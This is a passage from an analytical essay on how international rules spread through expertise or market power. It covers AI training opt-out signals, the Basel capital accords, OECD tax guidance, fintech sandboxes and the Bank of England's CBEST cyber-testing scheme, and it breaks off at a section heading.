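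The vocabulary would not bind anyone even if the group finished it. The December 2025 version of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) provides no means of enforcement and leaves recipients free to decide whether to respect a preference. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), a participant pointed out that the IETF has no mandate to rank legal instruments.

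On 30 October 2026, four large companies, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a signal without waiting for the group. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had submitted it the same day in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, an individual draft with no standing in the IETF. A site adds a rule to robots.txt addressed to AI training in general instead of to a named crawler, and it can exempt particular folders.

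*Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that none of the companies was reading the opt-out signal at the time of the announcement. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, and Google plans to start early that year. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises support "in the coming months" and describes the effort as voluntary. Anthropic has begun the work but has not given a date.

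Nobody yet knows whether AI companies comply with the new signal, and their record on the old one, robots.txt, is mixed. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues varied the rules on their university's websites and tracked 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and crawlers for AI search rarely checked the robots.txt file. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around such rules. Perplexity disputed this. OpenAI says it respects its existing controls and will continue to do so.

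Cooper thinks the four companies' signal may become the usual way to refuse AI training, whatever the IETF decides. She also notes that there is no equivalent signal for search, although Google and Microsoft, which run almost the whole web search market, could have offered one. A large AI company loses little by giving up one site's training data, but it could lose much more from a rule about what happens to pages in AI-assisted search. The working group has been stuck on a closely related subject since 2025.

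### Whose market share?

Most of the IETF's engineers work for large firms, so influence that seems to come from their expertise may come from their employers' market share. Alvestrand described individuals, not companies, as the basic unit of the IETF, but he worked for Cisco when he wrote that. Resnick worked for Qualcomm, and Google employed three of the four people who wrote the robots.txt standard.

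Resnick's procedure is a reasonable defence against firms that fill a meeting with their supporters, but not against a firm that controls what people use. TLS 1.3 spread quickly because a few companies make the browsers and host a large share of the web, and several of those companies' engineers had helped to write it. The AI training signal is a clearer case, because four companies may establish in a few months what volunteers could not agree on in nearly two years. The companies are extending the rule's reach, but Kelley took his definition of AI training from the working group's vocabulary, so the engineers determined what the rule means.

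Market share explains less in other cases. IBM and other leading computer makers publicly supported OSI and sold their own protocols, but TCP/IP prevailed over all of these protocols. Google and Facebook permanently enabled IPv6 in June 2012, yet about half of Google's users still connect over IPv4 because home and mobile internet providers also have to adopt IPv6.

TCP/IP also comes closest to passing the test for expertise. The engineers who designed it had no market of their own, and networks outside the United States were free to refuse it. It may fail the condition that no large power already wanted the rule, because the Defense Department wanted TCP/IP for its own networks. But American purchasing policy favoured OSI from 1988, and European governments favoured it throughout. In Drezner's theory, agreement between the United States and Europe is enough to set the world's rules. Here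 they broadly agreed on OSI, and the world adopted TCP/IP. Drezner could answer that neither power cared enough to enforce its choice. That is probably true, and it suggests that engineers have the most influence where governments have little at stake.

TLS 1.3 formally meets all three conditions. No large government had campaigned for it, and websites could have stayed with the previous version, which browsers still accept. But the test was designed to detect the influence of a country's market, and it misses the influence of Google's. The AI training signal fails the test outright. According to Cooper, most of the largest American and European AI companies have signed an EU code of practice that commits them to obey machine-readable preferences, and work on that code helped prompt the IETF's effort.

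## Committees of regulators: bank capital and corporate tax

The internet's engineers had the most influence where governments had little at stake. Bank supervisors have also written rules that spread around the world, but these are costly and governments care about them. The supervisors work through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Like the IETF, it can't compel anyone to comply, but its members are the authorities that decide which banks may do business in New York, London and Tokyo.

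Central bank governors from the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, created the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt shook currency and banking markets. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, according to the *History of the Basel Committee* by the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks that hosts the committee. Only developed countries were members until 2009, as Helleiner and Pagliari (2011) note in *The end of an era in international financial regulation*. The committee's conclusions have no legal force and were never meant to have any, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*. They take effect when members write them into their own rules.

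### What a capital ratio is

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, mostly the money they paid for shares plus the profits they left in the bank. If loans go bad, the owners lose this money before depositors lose anything. A capital ratio is a bank's capital divided by its assets, and the committee's version weights the assets by risk. The 1988 accord, now known as Basel I, set a minimum ratio of 8%, which banks had to reach by the end of 1992. Loans to companies counted in full, most home loans counted at half, and loans to the governments of rich countries didn't count at all.

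So a bank with $100 million in company loans and $100 million in home loans had risk-weighted assets of $150 million and needed 8% of that, or $12 million, in capital.

Capital costs a bank more than deposits because shareholders expect a higher return than savers do. A rival that can make the same loans with $6 million in capital can charge less for them. The accord was therefore costly to banks, yet twelve countries agreed on it.

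### Shared knowledge or American power

One possible reason is that the supervisors had come to see the danger in the same way. From the early 1980s, the committee's members compared how each country measured capital and worked out ways to make the figures comparable. Tony Porter, a political scientist, thinks such technical discussions give officials a shared understanding and make national interests less influential, partly because few politicians follow the discussions.

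Ethan Kapstein, who wrote the pioneering study of the accord, gives shared ideas a smaller role. His *Between power and purpose* (1992) attributes the common standard to American and British power and an aim the two countries shared. He doesn't claim that central bankers were an epistemic community, a network of experts whose common knowledge shapes policy. According to Helleiner and Pagliari, he was cautious because the officials disagreed on technical points and still served national interests.

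Other scholars think the accord mainly served American banks. After Latin American governments struggled to repay their debts in the early 1980s, Congress agreed to spend money on the crisis but demanded that American banks hold more capital. The bankers objected that foreign competitors, particularly Japanese ones, faced looser rules. Congress then tied the higher requirements to an international agreement, according to the Cato Institute's *Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*.

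US regulators proposed a risk-weighted rule in January 1986, and American banks protested. The regulators then turned to the Bank of England, which supervised banks that also faced Japanese competition. On 8 January 1987 the two sides published a common system. The Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) gave its main objective as bringing policies closer together "among countries with major banking centres". Seven of the world's ten largest banks were Japanese, and none of them could easily give up doing business in New York and London.

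Oatley and Nabors argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that the United States wanted to shift income from Japanese to American banks. In their view, the other countries agreed only after Washington used its power in financial markets to rule out keeping the status quo.

Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, also starts from American and British dominance but thinks that capital rules spread with little direct coercion, because lenders supply the penalty that a costly rule needs. Banks lend to each other constantly and can't see each other's risks clearly. Once the two main financial centres have a clear standard, a bank that falls short of it looks riskier to lenders, so its government has a reason to copy the standard. Simmons quotes the governor of Australia's central bank, who said that banks in countries that did not follow "risk being perceived as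 somewhat inferior institutions".

### What Japan feared and what it won

The timing of the accord suggests that power explains it better than expertise does. Tamura (2005), in *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation*, studied Japan's part in the accord, partly through interviews with officials. He reports that the committee had made little headway on common standards by the mid-1980s, which frustrated the Americans. In April 1987, three months after the joint proposal, the committee decided to use it as the basis for moving quickly, and it had a text by December. Supervisors can't have learned much about bank risk in those few months, whereas staying out of the accord had become far more dangerous.

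Japanese bankers complained that the proposal was politically motivated. They bargained over its terms anyway, because they thought being shut out of New York and London would be a disaster.

Even so, the talks also served the aims of Japan's Ministry of Finance, which had for years wanted Japanese banks to hold more capital. The banks had resisted, and officials now used the talks to put pressure on them, warning them privately that the outcome might be severe. The ministry insisted on one concession, which was that banks' unrealised gains on shares should count as capital. Japanese banks owned large blocks of shares that had risen far above their purchase price.

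In June 1987 the ministry put a technical argument to an American delegation. Under the joint proposal's formula, Japan's big banks had the lowest capital ratios, British banks had the highest and American banks fell in between. But Moody's, a credit rating agency, gave its top rating to nine Japanese banks and rated BankAmerica below investment grade. If the formula was sound, Moody's had ranked the Japanese and American banks in the wrong order. The Americans dropped their outright opposition to the concession. The argument was weaker than it looked, because the agencies were partly rating the Japanese government's willingness to rescue its banks.

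In September the Americans, British and Japanese agreed that banks could count 45% of the gains. Japanese banks paid tax of 50% to 60% on such gains when they sold the shares, so 45% was roughly what they would have had left. The 8% minimum had even less technical basis. Peter Cooke, who chaired the committee, said it was set "by the seat of the pants".

Japan, which had the biggest banks, prevailed over supervisors who had the better technical argument. American and British supervisors had objected that share prices were too volatile for gains on shares to count as capital, and German supervisors had opposed any looser definition of capital. Their concern proved justified when Tokyo's main share index fell from almost 39,000 at its peak in 1989 to around 19,000 for much of the early 1990s. In 1991 Salomon Brothers, an investment bank, estimated that Japan's eleven big city banks would have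 an average capital ratio of 8.39% with the index at 24,500, but only 7.40% at 18,500.

According to Tamura, both the ministry and the banks considered the accord a success in 1988, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Washington imposed a transfer on them. Some of his evidence comes from the Japanese negotiators, who had reason to remember the accord as a victory. But a manager at Dai-Ichi Kangyo Bank said at the time that the bank would use its capital ratio as a marketing tool once it was well above 8%. The banks' losses came later, and nobody in Washington could have counted on them.

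So power better explains why countries reached an agreement in 1987, and expertise explains part of its form. Countries disagreed about what counted as capital. The negotiators reused an idea from the early 1980s, when the committee had sorted capital into tiers to compare countries' banks. The first tier held the capital that everyone accepted, such as shareholders' equity. The second held the disputed kinds, including Japan's unrealised gains, and a bank could count these only up to the amount of its first tier. Like the engineer's standard C in the game with two companies, this let each country keep some of its own definition under a common rule.

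### Copying the rules and applying them

More than 100 countries had adopted the 1988 accord by the late 1990s, although it had no enforcement mechanism, according to Quillin, who studied its negotiation. Some had little obvious need for it. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020), a study of eleven countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, examines why poorer countries adopt even the accord's latest and most complex versions when their banks are small and mostly serve the domestic market.

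Countries may adopt the standard because they admire the committee's expertise. Quillin suggests another reason, remarking that supervisors everywhere "want to be seen to be enforcing" it. A finance ministry may adopt a respected rule to reassure foreign lenders, whether or not its supervisors have examined the rule. In that case, the ministry is responding to the committee's reputation, which is partly due to the importance of its members' markets.

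Governments that want the label more than the rule will probably adopt the rule on paper and apply it loosely. Andrew Walter found this in Indonesia, South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand, which came under pressure to adopt several Western financial standards after the mid-1990s. Helleiner and Pagliari, summarising his work, write that compliance was often "mock" where it was expensive for private firms and hard for outsiders to check. Japan, a member of the committee, did something similar. It wrote capital requirements into law in 1992, but when some of its major banks began to miss the standard later in the decade, officials changed the accounting rules for shareholdings so that the reported ratios rose.

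The committee began checking its members' rules in 2012. Teams of supervisors from other countries compare a member's regulations with the Basel text, and the committee grades them as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. By 2016 it had reviewed every member's rules on risk-based capital. According to the BIS, many members corrected their rules during these reviews, so inspection by knowledgeable peers does change some details.

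In December 2014 the committee graded the United States largely compliant and the European Union materially non-compliant. One objection was that the EU exempted many derivatives contracts with ordinary companies from a capital charge for the risk that the customer's credit would worsen. The committee cannot fine or exclude members, and the EU has kept the exemption, including in its newest rules.

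Drezner thinks publishing such verdicts can be a form of market power, because lenders and rating agencies can act on them. Banks react when the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, puts a country on its grey list. But lenders are unlikely to shun the whole EU over a derivatives charge. A poor grade is therefore a weak threat to the members whose departures from the rules matter most.

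### Waiting for the Americans

The committee rewrote its rules after the financial crisis of 2007–09, in a package called Basel III, and finished the last part in 2017. That part was meant partly to limit how far banks could reduce their capital requirements by using their own risk models. A bank's risk-weighted assets now can't fall below 72.5% of what the committee's standard method gives.

The United States had not adopted a final rule by the end of 2025, eight years later. US regulators proposed a version in July 2023 that they estimated would raise the largest banks' capital requirements by about 16% overall. The banks campaigned against it, partly through television advertisements. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a revision that would raise requirements by about 9% for the eight biggest banks. His successor, Michelle Bowman,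 began work on a new version.

The EU applied most of the package from January 2025 but postponed the rules on trading risk twice, eventually to January 2027. In January 2025 the Bank of England moved its main start date to January 2027. Both attributed their delays partly to uncertainty about what the United States would do.

The history of bank capital rules is good evidence for the market-power explanation. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on rules, and other countries followed within a year. After 2017 supervisors had a more detailed agreement and far more experience of working together, but when the United States hesitated, Europe and Britain slowed down. European supervisors still held the same view of the risks of trading, but their governments didn't want European banks to bear a cost in trading that American competitors escaped.

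### When the banks know more than the supervisors

A regulator's position can also be weaker if the companies it supervises have most of the expertise. This became a problem for the committee in the 1990s, when banks were trading more and supervisors wanted them to hold capital against sudden falls in market prices.

In 1993 the committee proposed a simple formula for calculating every bank's capital requirement. The Institute of International Finance, a lobby and research group for large international banks, replied that the formula gave banks no reason to build better systems for measuring risk. In 1995 the committee proposed letting banks with adequate systems use their own models instead, and it adopted the change in 1996. Tamura reports that banking had developed faster than regulators' ability to understand it.

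The next version of the accord, Basel II, appeared in 2004 and extended the approach to loans. Large banks could now use their own estimates of how likely a borrower was to default, so they helped to calculate how much capital they had to hold. In his comments for *Architects of Stability*, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics, asked whether large banks' interests had driven both accords and how far the banks had "captured" the regulators, meaning that the regulators had come to serve the industry they were supposed to control.

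Ranjit Lall argued in 2012 that this happened with Basel II, and he emphasised timing. Large international banks learned about the committee's plans early, often through personal contacts, and shaped the proposals while they were still open. Smaller banks and banks from developing countries got involved after the main choices had been made. In his account, the largest banks gained an advantage over their competitors, and the rules failed to meet the committee's own aims.

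Kevin Young, also writing in 2012, studied the record of lobbying over Basel II and was more sceptical. He found that lobbying sometimes hardened the supervisors' position, and that the industry's extraordinary access to the committee did not reliably give it influence. For example, big banks wanted the committee to accept their models of losses across a whole loan portfolio. Basel II accepted only certain estimates from the banks, such as the probability of default, and put these into the committee's own formula.

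The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Lall mainly asks which banks did better out of the final rules, and a bank can lose many arguments with the committee and still do better than its rivals. Young's work is a reason not to infer capture from the number of meetings. Neither study can show what the committee would have written without the lobbying.

Basel II relied on calculations that supervisors found hard to check. According to the BIS, many people had lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios by the peak of the financial crisis, and the committee's own studies found a worrying amount of variation in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets. The 72.5% floor was part of the committee's response.

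### How African tax officials narrowed a rule

For its first three decades, the committee's members were all supervisors from rich countries. Negotiations over how to divide the taxable profits of multinational companies between countries are a better test of what expertise can do for countries without large markets, because many poor countries now take part. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has long written the main guidance. Since 2016 it has done so through the Inclusive Framework, which has more than 140 member jurisdictions, officially on an equal footing.

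Three scholars of international taxation interviewed 48 negotiators and other experts and obtained attendance records for meetings from 2015 to 2019. They found that countries took part on far from equal terms. Countries outside both the OECD and the G20 group of large economies made up 67% of the membership but supplied only 11% of the people in the technical working groups. One official described reading the documents on the plane to Paris and running a department back home during the meetings.

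The researchers collected seven cases in which somebody claimed that developing countries had influenced the rules, and described three in detail. The first claim turned out to be wrong. It concerned the "sixth method", which uses public market prices to value commodities that one part of a company sells to another. This makes it harder for a mining company to shift profits abroad by selling ore cheaply to its own subsidiary. The OECD and the African Tax Administration Forum (ATAF), an association of African tax authorities, had presented the method's place in OECD guidance as a success for developing countries.

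According to the interviews, Argentina and other large emerging economies had pushed for the method. African officials gained observer seats only in January 2015, months before the final decisions, and this access alone achieved almost nothing. The resulting text was "very watered down", and ATAF members did not adopt the method in their tax laws.

Three years later the African officials did much better. Since 2010 the OECD had promoted the Authorised OECD Approach to taxing a company's foreign branches. It treats a branch as if it were a separate company trading with its head office. For example, if a branch in Kenya earns 100 and the rule treats it as paying its head office 30 for services and the use of a brand, Kenya can tax only 70. The approach tends to favour the countries where multinationals have their headquarters.

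In 2016 the OECD began writing new guidance on branches, and African officials wanted to make sure the guidance didn't endorse the approach for everyone. Other delegates repeatedly passed over their concerns. When the working group was about to agree, the African delegates jointly withheld their consent, which stopped the discussion. The final guidance, published in 2018, says that it does not extend the approach to countries that have not adopted it in their treaties or laws.

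A delegate from a smaller developed country approached the African officials afterwards. That country had raised the same objection earlier but had given up when it was outnumbered. The African officials succeeded partly because they had prepared together. ATAF had created a technical committee in 2015, which met before important OECD sessions to agree on a position, so the few delegates who could travel spoke for 38 countries. The officials also got to know their counterparts, some of whom admitted in private that they understood the objection but could not support it in the meetings.

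The third case began in 2018, when the G24, a group of developing countries that coordinates on financial matters, proposed a way to tax companies that sell online in a country without having an office there. The proposal competed with American and British ones. The OECD's attempt at a compromise used none of the G24 proposal's main technical components, and one of the proposal's drafters told the researchers that the result was far from a victory. But the compromise included a simpler method for calculating one part of a company's taxable profit, which developing countries had long wanted. OECD staff also began sending G24 officials papers in advance. One staff member recalled testing an idea with the American, Indian and Nigerian delegates first, and chose the last two "because they're smart".

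The researchers call these gains narrow because they changed particular passages and procedures, while the great powers still set the agenda. Small changes in wording can still matter a lot, since courts and tax officials consult OECD guidance even in countries that had no part in writing it. The researchers also checked some rival explanations. They found no sign in the interviews that political leaders had intervened, and the African objection went against a firm consensus among the larger OECD members, so accepting it was unlikely to be a minor concession.

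Market power is harder to rule out. India chaired the G24 when the proposal on online companies appeared, and a bloc of African countries has more influence than any one of them. The evidence also comes largely from participants, some of whom were describing their own achievements. But the researchers used the same approach to reject the claim about the sixth method, which makes their account of the later success more credible.

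### What expertise adds inside the committee

The African tax officials had very little expertise by the measures Bach and Newman use, such as staff and budget. Their knowledge was useful because other specialists took it seriously and because the officials knew which sentence to change. If a delegation withholds consent for reasons nobody respects, the others may pressure it until it gives way, but if it can explain the problem and propose better wording, they have a way to reach agreement.

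The officials and Japan both used technical knowledge to get better terms, but each also needed something to bargain with. The officials had the right to withhold consent, and Japan had its enormous banks. The German, British and American supervisors who warned about share prices knew more than most, but they gave up much of their objection to get Japan's signature. Knowledge therefore seems to have most effect on the parts of a rule that powerful members wouldn't delay an agreement to protect.

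The Basel accords fail the test for expertise, since the committee's members had the largest markets and two of them already wanted the rule. The African success comes closer. The countries had small markets, and the large powers preferred a different text and could have refused the change. But the officials won only an assurance that other countries' rule would not apply to them. They did not persuade any country with a large market to tax its own companies differently.

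## Regulatory sandboxes in Britain and Singapore

Regulatory sandboxes spread to more than fifty countries in about four years without a committee like the one that spread bank capital rules. In a sandbox, a regulator lets a company try a new product on real customers for a limited time, under close supervision and often with some requirements relaxed. The name comes from software, where developers run suspicious code in isolation so that it can't damage anything else. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) credits Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) with popularising the term. Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), took up the idea within months.

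### PolicyPal's six months

PolicyPal, a start-up in Singapore, made an app for people who found their insurance confusing. Customers photographed their policies, and the software checked them for gaps or duplicate cover. PolicyPal also wanted to sell insurance through the app, which required a licence. According to OpenGov Asia, the company's technology was untested and it couldn't meet MAS's criteria, which included a track record and financial requirements.

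PolicyPal was the first company in MAS's sandbox, and its test ran from 2 March to 31 August 2017, according to Pinsent Masons' *MAS approves first fintech sandbox user*. MAS granted the company exemptions but let it sell only to a limited pool of customers. Each customer first had to read a disclaimer that the company was outside the usual rules, according to Finch Capital's *Singapore regulators apply sandbox to support local fintech start up*.

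MAS requires companies to comply fully with the rules when they leave the sandbox. PolicyPal began business as a registered insurance broker on 1 September, the day after its test ended (Fintech News Singapore, 2017). The sandbox had postponed the licensing requirements and given PolicyPal six months to build up some of the track record it lacked.

In Britain, the FCA asks whether a product falls within its remit, is genuinely new, benefits consumers and is ready to test, and whether the company needs the regulator's support. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* describes the next steps. Staff screen out some applications, and a panel of senior officials decides on the rest within 8 to 12 weeks. An accepted company usually applies for a restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the agreed test. It tests for about six months, submits a report and can then ask the FCA to lift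 the restrictions.

The FCA can also waive its own rules for the test or promise in writing not to take disciplinary action, but it can't waive national or international law, according to its *Regulatory Sandbox*. MAS can relax requirements such as those on a company's capital and board composition, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2025* (2025).

The two schemes differ more in size than in design. The FCA had accepted 172 of 629 applications by the end of 2023, and it accepted 30 more in the two years to March 2026, according to the FCA (2026). Singapore accepted 19 companies in nine years, and 15 of them later got a licence, according to MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On Statistics* (2025). MAS has never approved an application for Sandbox Plus, one of its three sandbox categories, mostly because applicants proposed things that already existed in Singapore.

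### Which came first

Britain's regulatory sandbox came before Singapore's. The FCA announced it in November 2015, and the first companies entered on 7 November 2016. MAS opened a consultation on Singapore's sandbox in June 2016, which some accounts give as its start date, and published the final guidelines on 16 November (MAS, 2016). Buckley (2020), in *Building Fintech Ecosystems*, lists Singapore among the jurisdictions that quickly followed the FCA.

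Other regulators had tried much the same thing earlier under different names. In 2004 the central bank of the Philippines, which had no rules on mobile money, let two telephone companies test it under close supervision, and in 2009 the bank issued guidelines based on the experience. In 2012 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau started Project Catalyst to encourage consumer-friendly innovation. Neither prompted as much imitation as the British announcement did.

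### What the copies had in common

By 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 sandboxes for fintech (financial services built on new technology) in 57 countries. About 70% were in emerging and developing economies, and more than half had appeared in 2018 and 2019. The Datasphere Initiative (2026), a research organisation, has since listed 263 sandboxes in 93 countries. The two figures can't be compared to measure growth, because the later one covers every industry and includes some schemes that aren't called sandboxes. Some recent sandboxes aren't voluntary copies, because the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

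The fintech sandboxes had the same basic design as Britain's. All of them set a time limit on tests, from two weeks to two years, and most had some consumer protection. Most were open to fintech in general, but a few focused on one area, such as insurance or digital identity. Common law and civil law countries adopted them equally readily.

Brunei copied some of the wording too. The Singaporean guidelines say companies may hold back "where it is less clear whether a new financial service complies" with the law. The same words, and several on either side of them, open a paragraph in the *FinTech Regulatory Sandbox Guidelines* (2020) from Brunei's monetary authority, AMBD, which amended rules it first issued in 2017. This is good evidence that the drafters worked from the Singaporean text, but it doesn't show that they checked whether the scheme suited Brunei, which has fewer than half a million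 people.

The World Bank cites a finding that roughly a quarter of regulators launched their sandboxes without first assessing whether a sandbox made sense. It also reports that some governments wanted to emulate other countries.

### Do sandboxes work?

Most of these governments also acted before anyone had systematically measured the results. In 2020, the Bank for International Settlements published *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, which Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues describe as the first such evaluation. They studied 56 companies that entered the British sandbox in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. The staggered entry let them compare companies already in the sandbox with those that entered later.

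Companies raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000, in the two years after entering the sandbox. A company had a 6.1% chance of raising any money in an average quarter, and entry increased that chance by 3.1 percentage points, or about half. Because companies raised nothing in most quarters, the 15% figure depends on how the calculation treats zeros. Cornelli and colleagues say their results hold up under other methods, but the increase in the chance of raising money is easier to interpret.

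They then matched 54 of the companies with 158 similar ones that never entered, and again found an increase of about 15%. About 75% of the sandbox companies were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60% of the others.

The main difficulty is selection, because the FCA had turned away about two thirds of applicants and the companies it chose may already have been more promising. Comparing them with later entrants helps, because the FCA chose those too. But a company may apply just when its product is ready to sell, or put off raising money until it has been accepted. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that entry isn't random. They found the strongest effect in the first year, which suggests that acceptance reassured investors, though postponed fundraising would produce the same pattern. Comparing the chosen companies with those the FCA narrowly refused would be more convincing, but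 the FCA doesn't publish the names of companies it refuses.

The extra money came especially from investors who were based abroad or had not backed the company before. These investors would benefit most from knowing that a regulator had looked at the company. If the sandbox works by reassuring them, much of its value comes from the FCA's reputation, which another country can't acquire by adopting the same procedure. Companies seem to value the endorsement, since the FCA now warns them not to apply for that reason. According to the FCA's *Theme 4*, the regulator accepted only 10% of applications in 2025/26, and most often refused because the company didn't need support or its product wasn't new.

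The evidence on whole industries is more mixed. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found that the British scheme also had benefits beyond the companies that took part. Ojeda Plasencia (2023), in a master's thesis on the European Economic Area, found that sandboxes had no significant effect on fintech funding between 2013 and 2021. Both could be right, since the British sandbox may have helped while the average European one did little. The thesis, which compared some thirty countries, could also have missed a modest effect.

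Some regulators that copied the sandbox model had to close theirs because no company was ready to test in it, according to the World Bank. Sandboxes are also expensive for a small regulator, and CGAP's *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows* is based on responses from regulators in 28 countries. The World Economic Forum (2024) reported that sandboxes had fallen out of favour in some jurisdictions.

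Linking the sandboxes proved harder than copying them. In 2018 the FCA proposed a global sandbox in which a company could test in several countries at once, and more than 60 regulators and other organisations joined the resulting network as members or observers. The network received 40 applications for its first pilot and chose eight companies, but none succeeded because they could not get through every regulator's separate application process.

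### Imitation or influence?

Brunei chose to copy Singapore's text, which is imitation rather than influence. A rule has influence only if it changes what foreigners must do or moves another government towards something the rule's makers wanted. Singapore's sandbox did not oblige anyone in Brunei to do anything, and MAS probably had little at stake in whether Brunei had one.

The copying nonetheless passes the test for expertise, because Singapore has a small market, no large power had campaigned for sandboxes, and Brunei was free to refuse. But the test doesn't account for how little adopters give up. A sandbox takes some government staff time and requires nothing of the country's banks, so a regulator doesn't need much persuading to set one up. A fashionable idea that is easy to adopt can pass the test even if its makers know no more than anyone else. The early adopters could not have known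 whether the British scheme worked, because the FCA didn't know yet either.

Singapore has influence over some foreign companies. A foreign bank that wants to do business from Singapore has to follow MAS's rules there, even if most of its clients live elsewhere in Asia. Finance made up about 12% of the economy and employed about 154,000 people, according to a government minister's speech, *Staying on Top of Our Game* (Ong 2017). Singapore's leverage therefore comes much more from companies wanting to be there than from the number of Singaporean customers. It is weaker than the EU's leverage over phone sellers, because Bradford's conditions include a target that can't move, and much of Singapore's financial business could move to Hong Kong.

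Competence is one reason companies want to be in Singapore, so it is hard to separate the influence of its expertise from that of its position as a financial centre. A bank may value a MAS licence because other people trust MAS. But the Philippine test suggests that competence alone gets little attention. The Philippines, which is not a main financial centre, had a capable regulator that let companies experiment more than ten years before London did and wrote usable rules from the results. Yet the World Bank knows of only a few emerging economies that have used the method successfully. The comparison is imperfect, because fintech was a much smaller industry in 2004 and the FCA's scheme had a memorable name and a published procedure. Even so, Singapore's position as a financial centre seems to better explain both the attention it gets and why foreign firms obey its rules.

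Ravi Menon, who then ran the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), argued that Singapore had to embrace fintech to remain one of the world's top financial centres (Menon, in *Singapore FinTech journey 2.0*).

Singapore's regulatory competence is more evident in its ordinary rules than in its sandbox, which its authorities have called a tool of last resort. By late 2017 the Monetary Authority of Singapore had received more than 30 sandbox applications, and it told half of the applicants that they could launch without the sandbox. A government that copied the sandbox was therefore copying a part of Singaporean regulation that few companies needed. The ordinary rules are longer and less well known, and they depend on officials who can quickly tell which new products already comply.

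### The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement

Singapore has also tried to spread the content of its rules. In 2020 it signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement with Chile and New Zealand. The agreement's coverage includes electronic invoices, paperless customs documents, digital identities, cross-border data flows and AI. Other countries may join if they meet its standards. The Hinrich Foundation's *How are small and mid-sized economies reshaping global digital trade rulemaking* argues that the founders gained disproportionate influence by designing the agreement and its terms of entry.

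South Korea, whose economy is larger than those of the three founders combined, joined in 2024. This goes further than Brunei's copying, since South Korea made a commitment to other governments on terms the founders had written. It is less clear whether South Korea had to change anything at home. The Hinrich Foundation says the agreement's provisions are gradually informing wider trade negotiations, but it doesn't name a larger economy that changed its law as a result.

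Much of the agreement, including the part on electronic invoices, consists of coordination rules, which small countries can shape by producing a sensible draft early.

The articles on data are more demanding, because they restrict a government's power to keep data inside its borders. They follow the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact that the United States helped to write and then abandoned in 2017, so they don't meet the condition that no large power already wanted the rule. All three founders had signed the pact's successor in 2018. The founders also left the data articles out of the agreement's procedure for settling disputes, so a member that breaks them faces no formal penalty under the agreement.

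China, which has also sought to join, would be a stronger test because its law restricts the transfer of some data abroad, and joining on the founders' terms would presumably mean relaxing those restrictions.

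## British standards adopted abroad

A borrowed method has more effect when a large jurisdiction makes it compulsory. Brunei's regulator copied Singapore's sandbox, but no company in Brunei had to enter it. Incorporation means that a larger rule-maker writes a smaller one's method into its own rules, so the larger market's enforcement power backs the smaller one's expertise. The best British example is CBEST, a scheme in which accredited testers attack a bank's live computer systems as real criminals or hostile governments might. The Bank of England launched it in 2014, and it was the first such scheme led by a central bank, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Bank of England works with CREST to deliver cyber security framework*.

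### How a CBEST test works

CBEST examines how a whole organisation, including its staff, copes with a particular kind of attacker, whereas an ordinary penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in a single system. Regulators usually choose which firms to test, but a firm can also ask for a test, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The 2024 edition of the Bank's *CBEST Implementation Guide* puts the average length at 9 to 12 months.

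1. Initiation takes about six weeks. The bank forms a control group, a handful of senior people who are the only staff allowed to know about the test, and gives the project a code name. The group and the regulator agree which systems to attack and what the testers should try to achieve, such as altering payment records. The bank then hires accredited specialists, some to research its likely attackers and others to imitate them.
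2. Threat intelligence takes about ten weeks. The researchers study the bank from outside, looking for leaked data or a badly protected server, and try not to alert its security staff. They work out who might plausibly attack the bank and write scenarios modelled on real attacks. The regulator comments on these at a three-hour workshop.
3. Penetration testing takes about 14 weeks. The testers carry out the scenarios on the systems the bank is using that day, because a copy would not show whether its security staff notice. They stop short of real damage, and the control group can halt the test at any time. Afterwards the testers assess how well the bank detected and responded to them.
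4. Closure takes about four weeks. The bank finishes a plan to repair the weaknesses, and the regulator supervises the repairs.

Real attackers may prepare for months and can ignore the law. The bank partly offsets these advantages by giving the researchers information about its systems.

The bank also chooses and pays its testers, which gives them a reason to go easy on it. To counter this, the Bank of England accredits the testing companies, and CREST, an industry body, examines the people who lead the tests. Testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has left weak systems out of the test, warned its security staff or pressed them for a good result. The bank must report testers who manipulate the process.

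Much of the expertise in CBEST therefore lies in trained people and in safeguards against cheating, which are harder to copy than a procedure. The Bank of England made the procedure easy to copy. An earlier edition, its *CBEST Implementation Guide* (2016), carries a licence that lets anyone reuse and adapt the text, even commercially, if they give credit.

### The Dutch version

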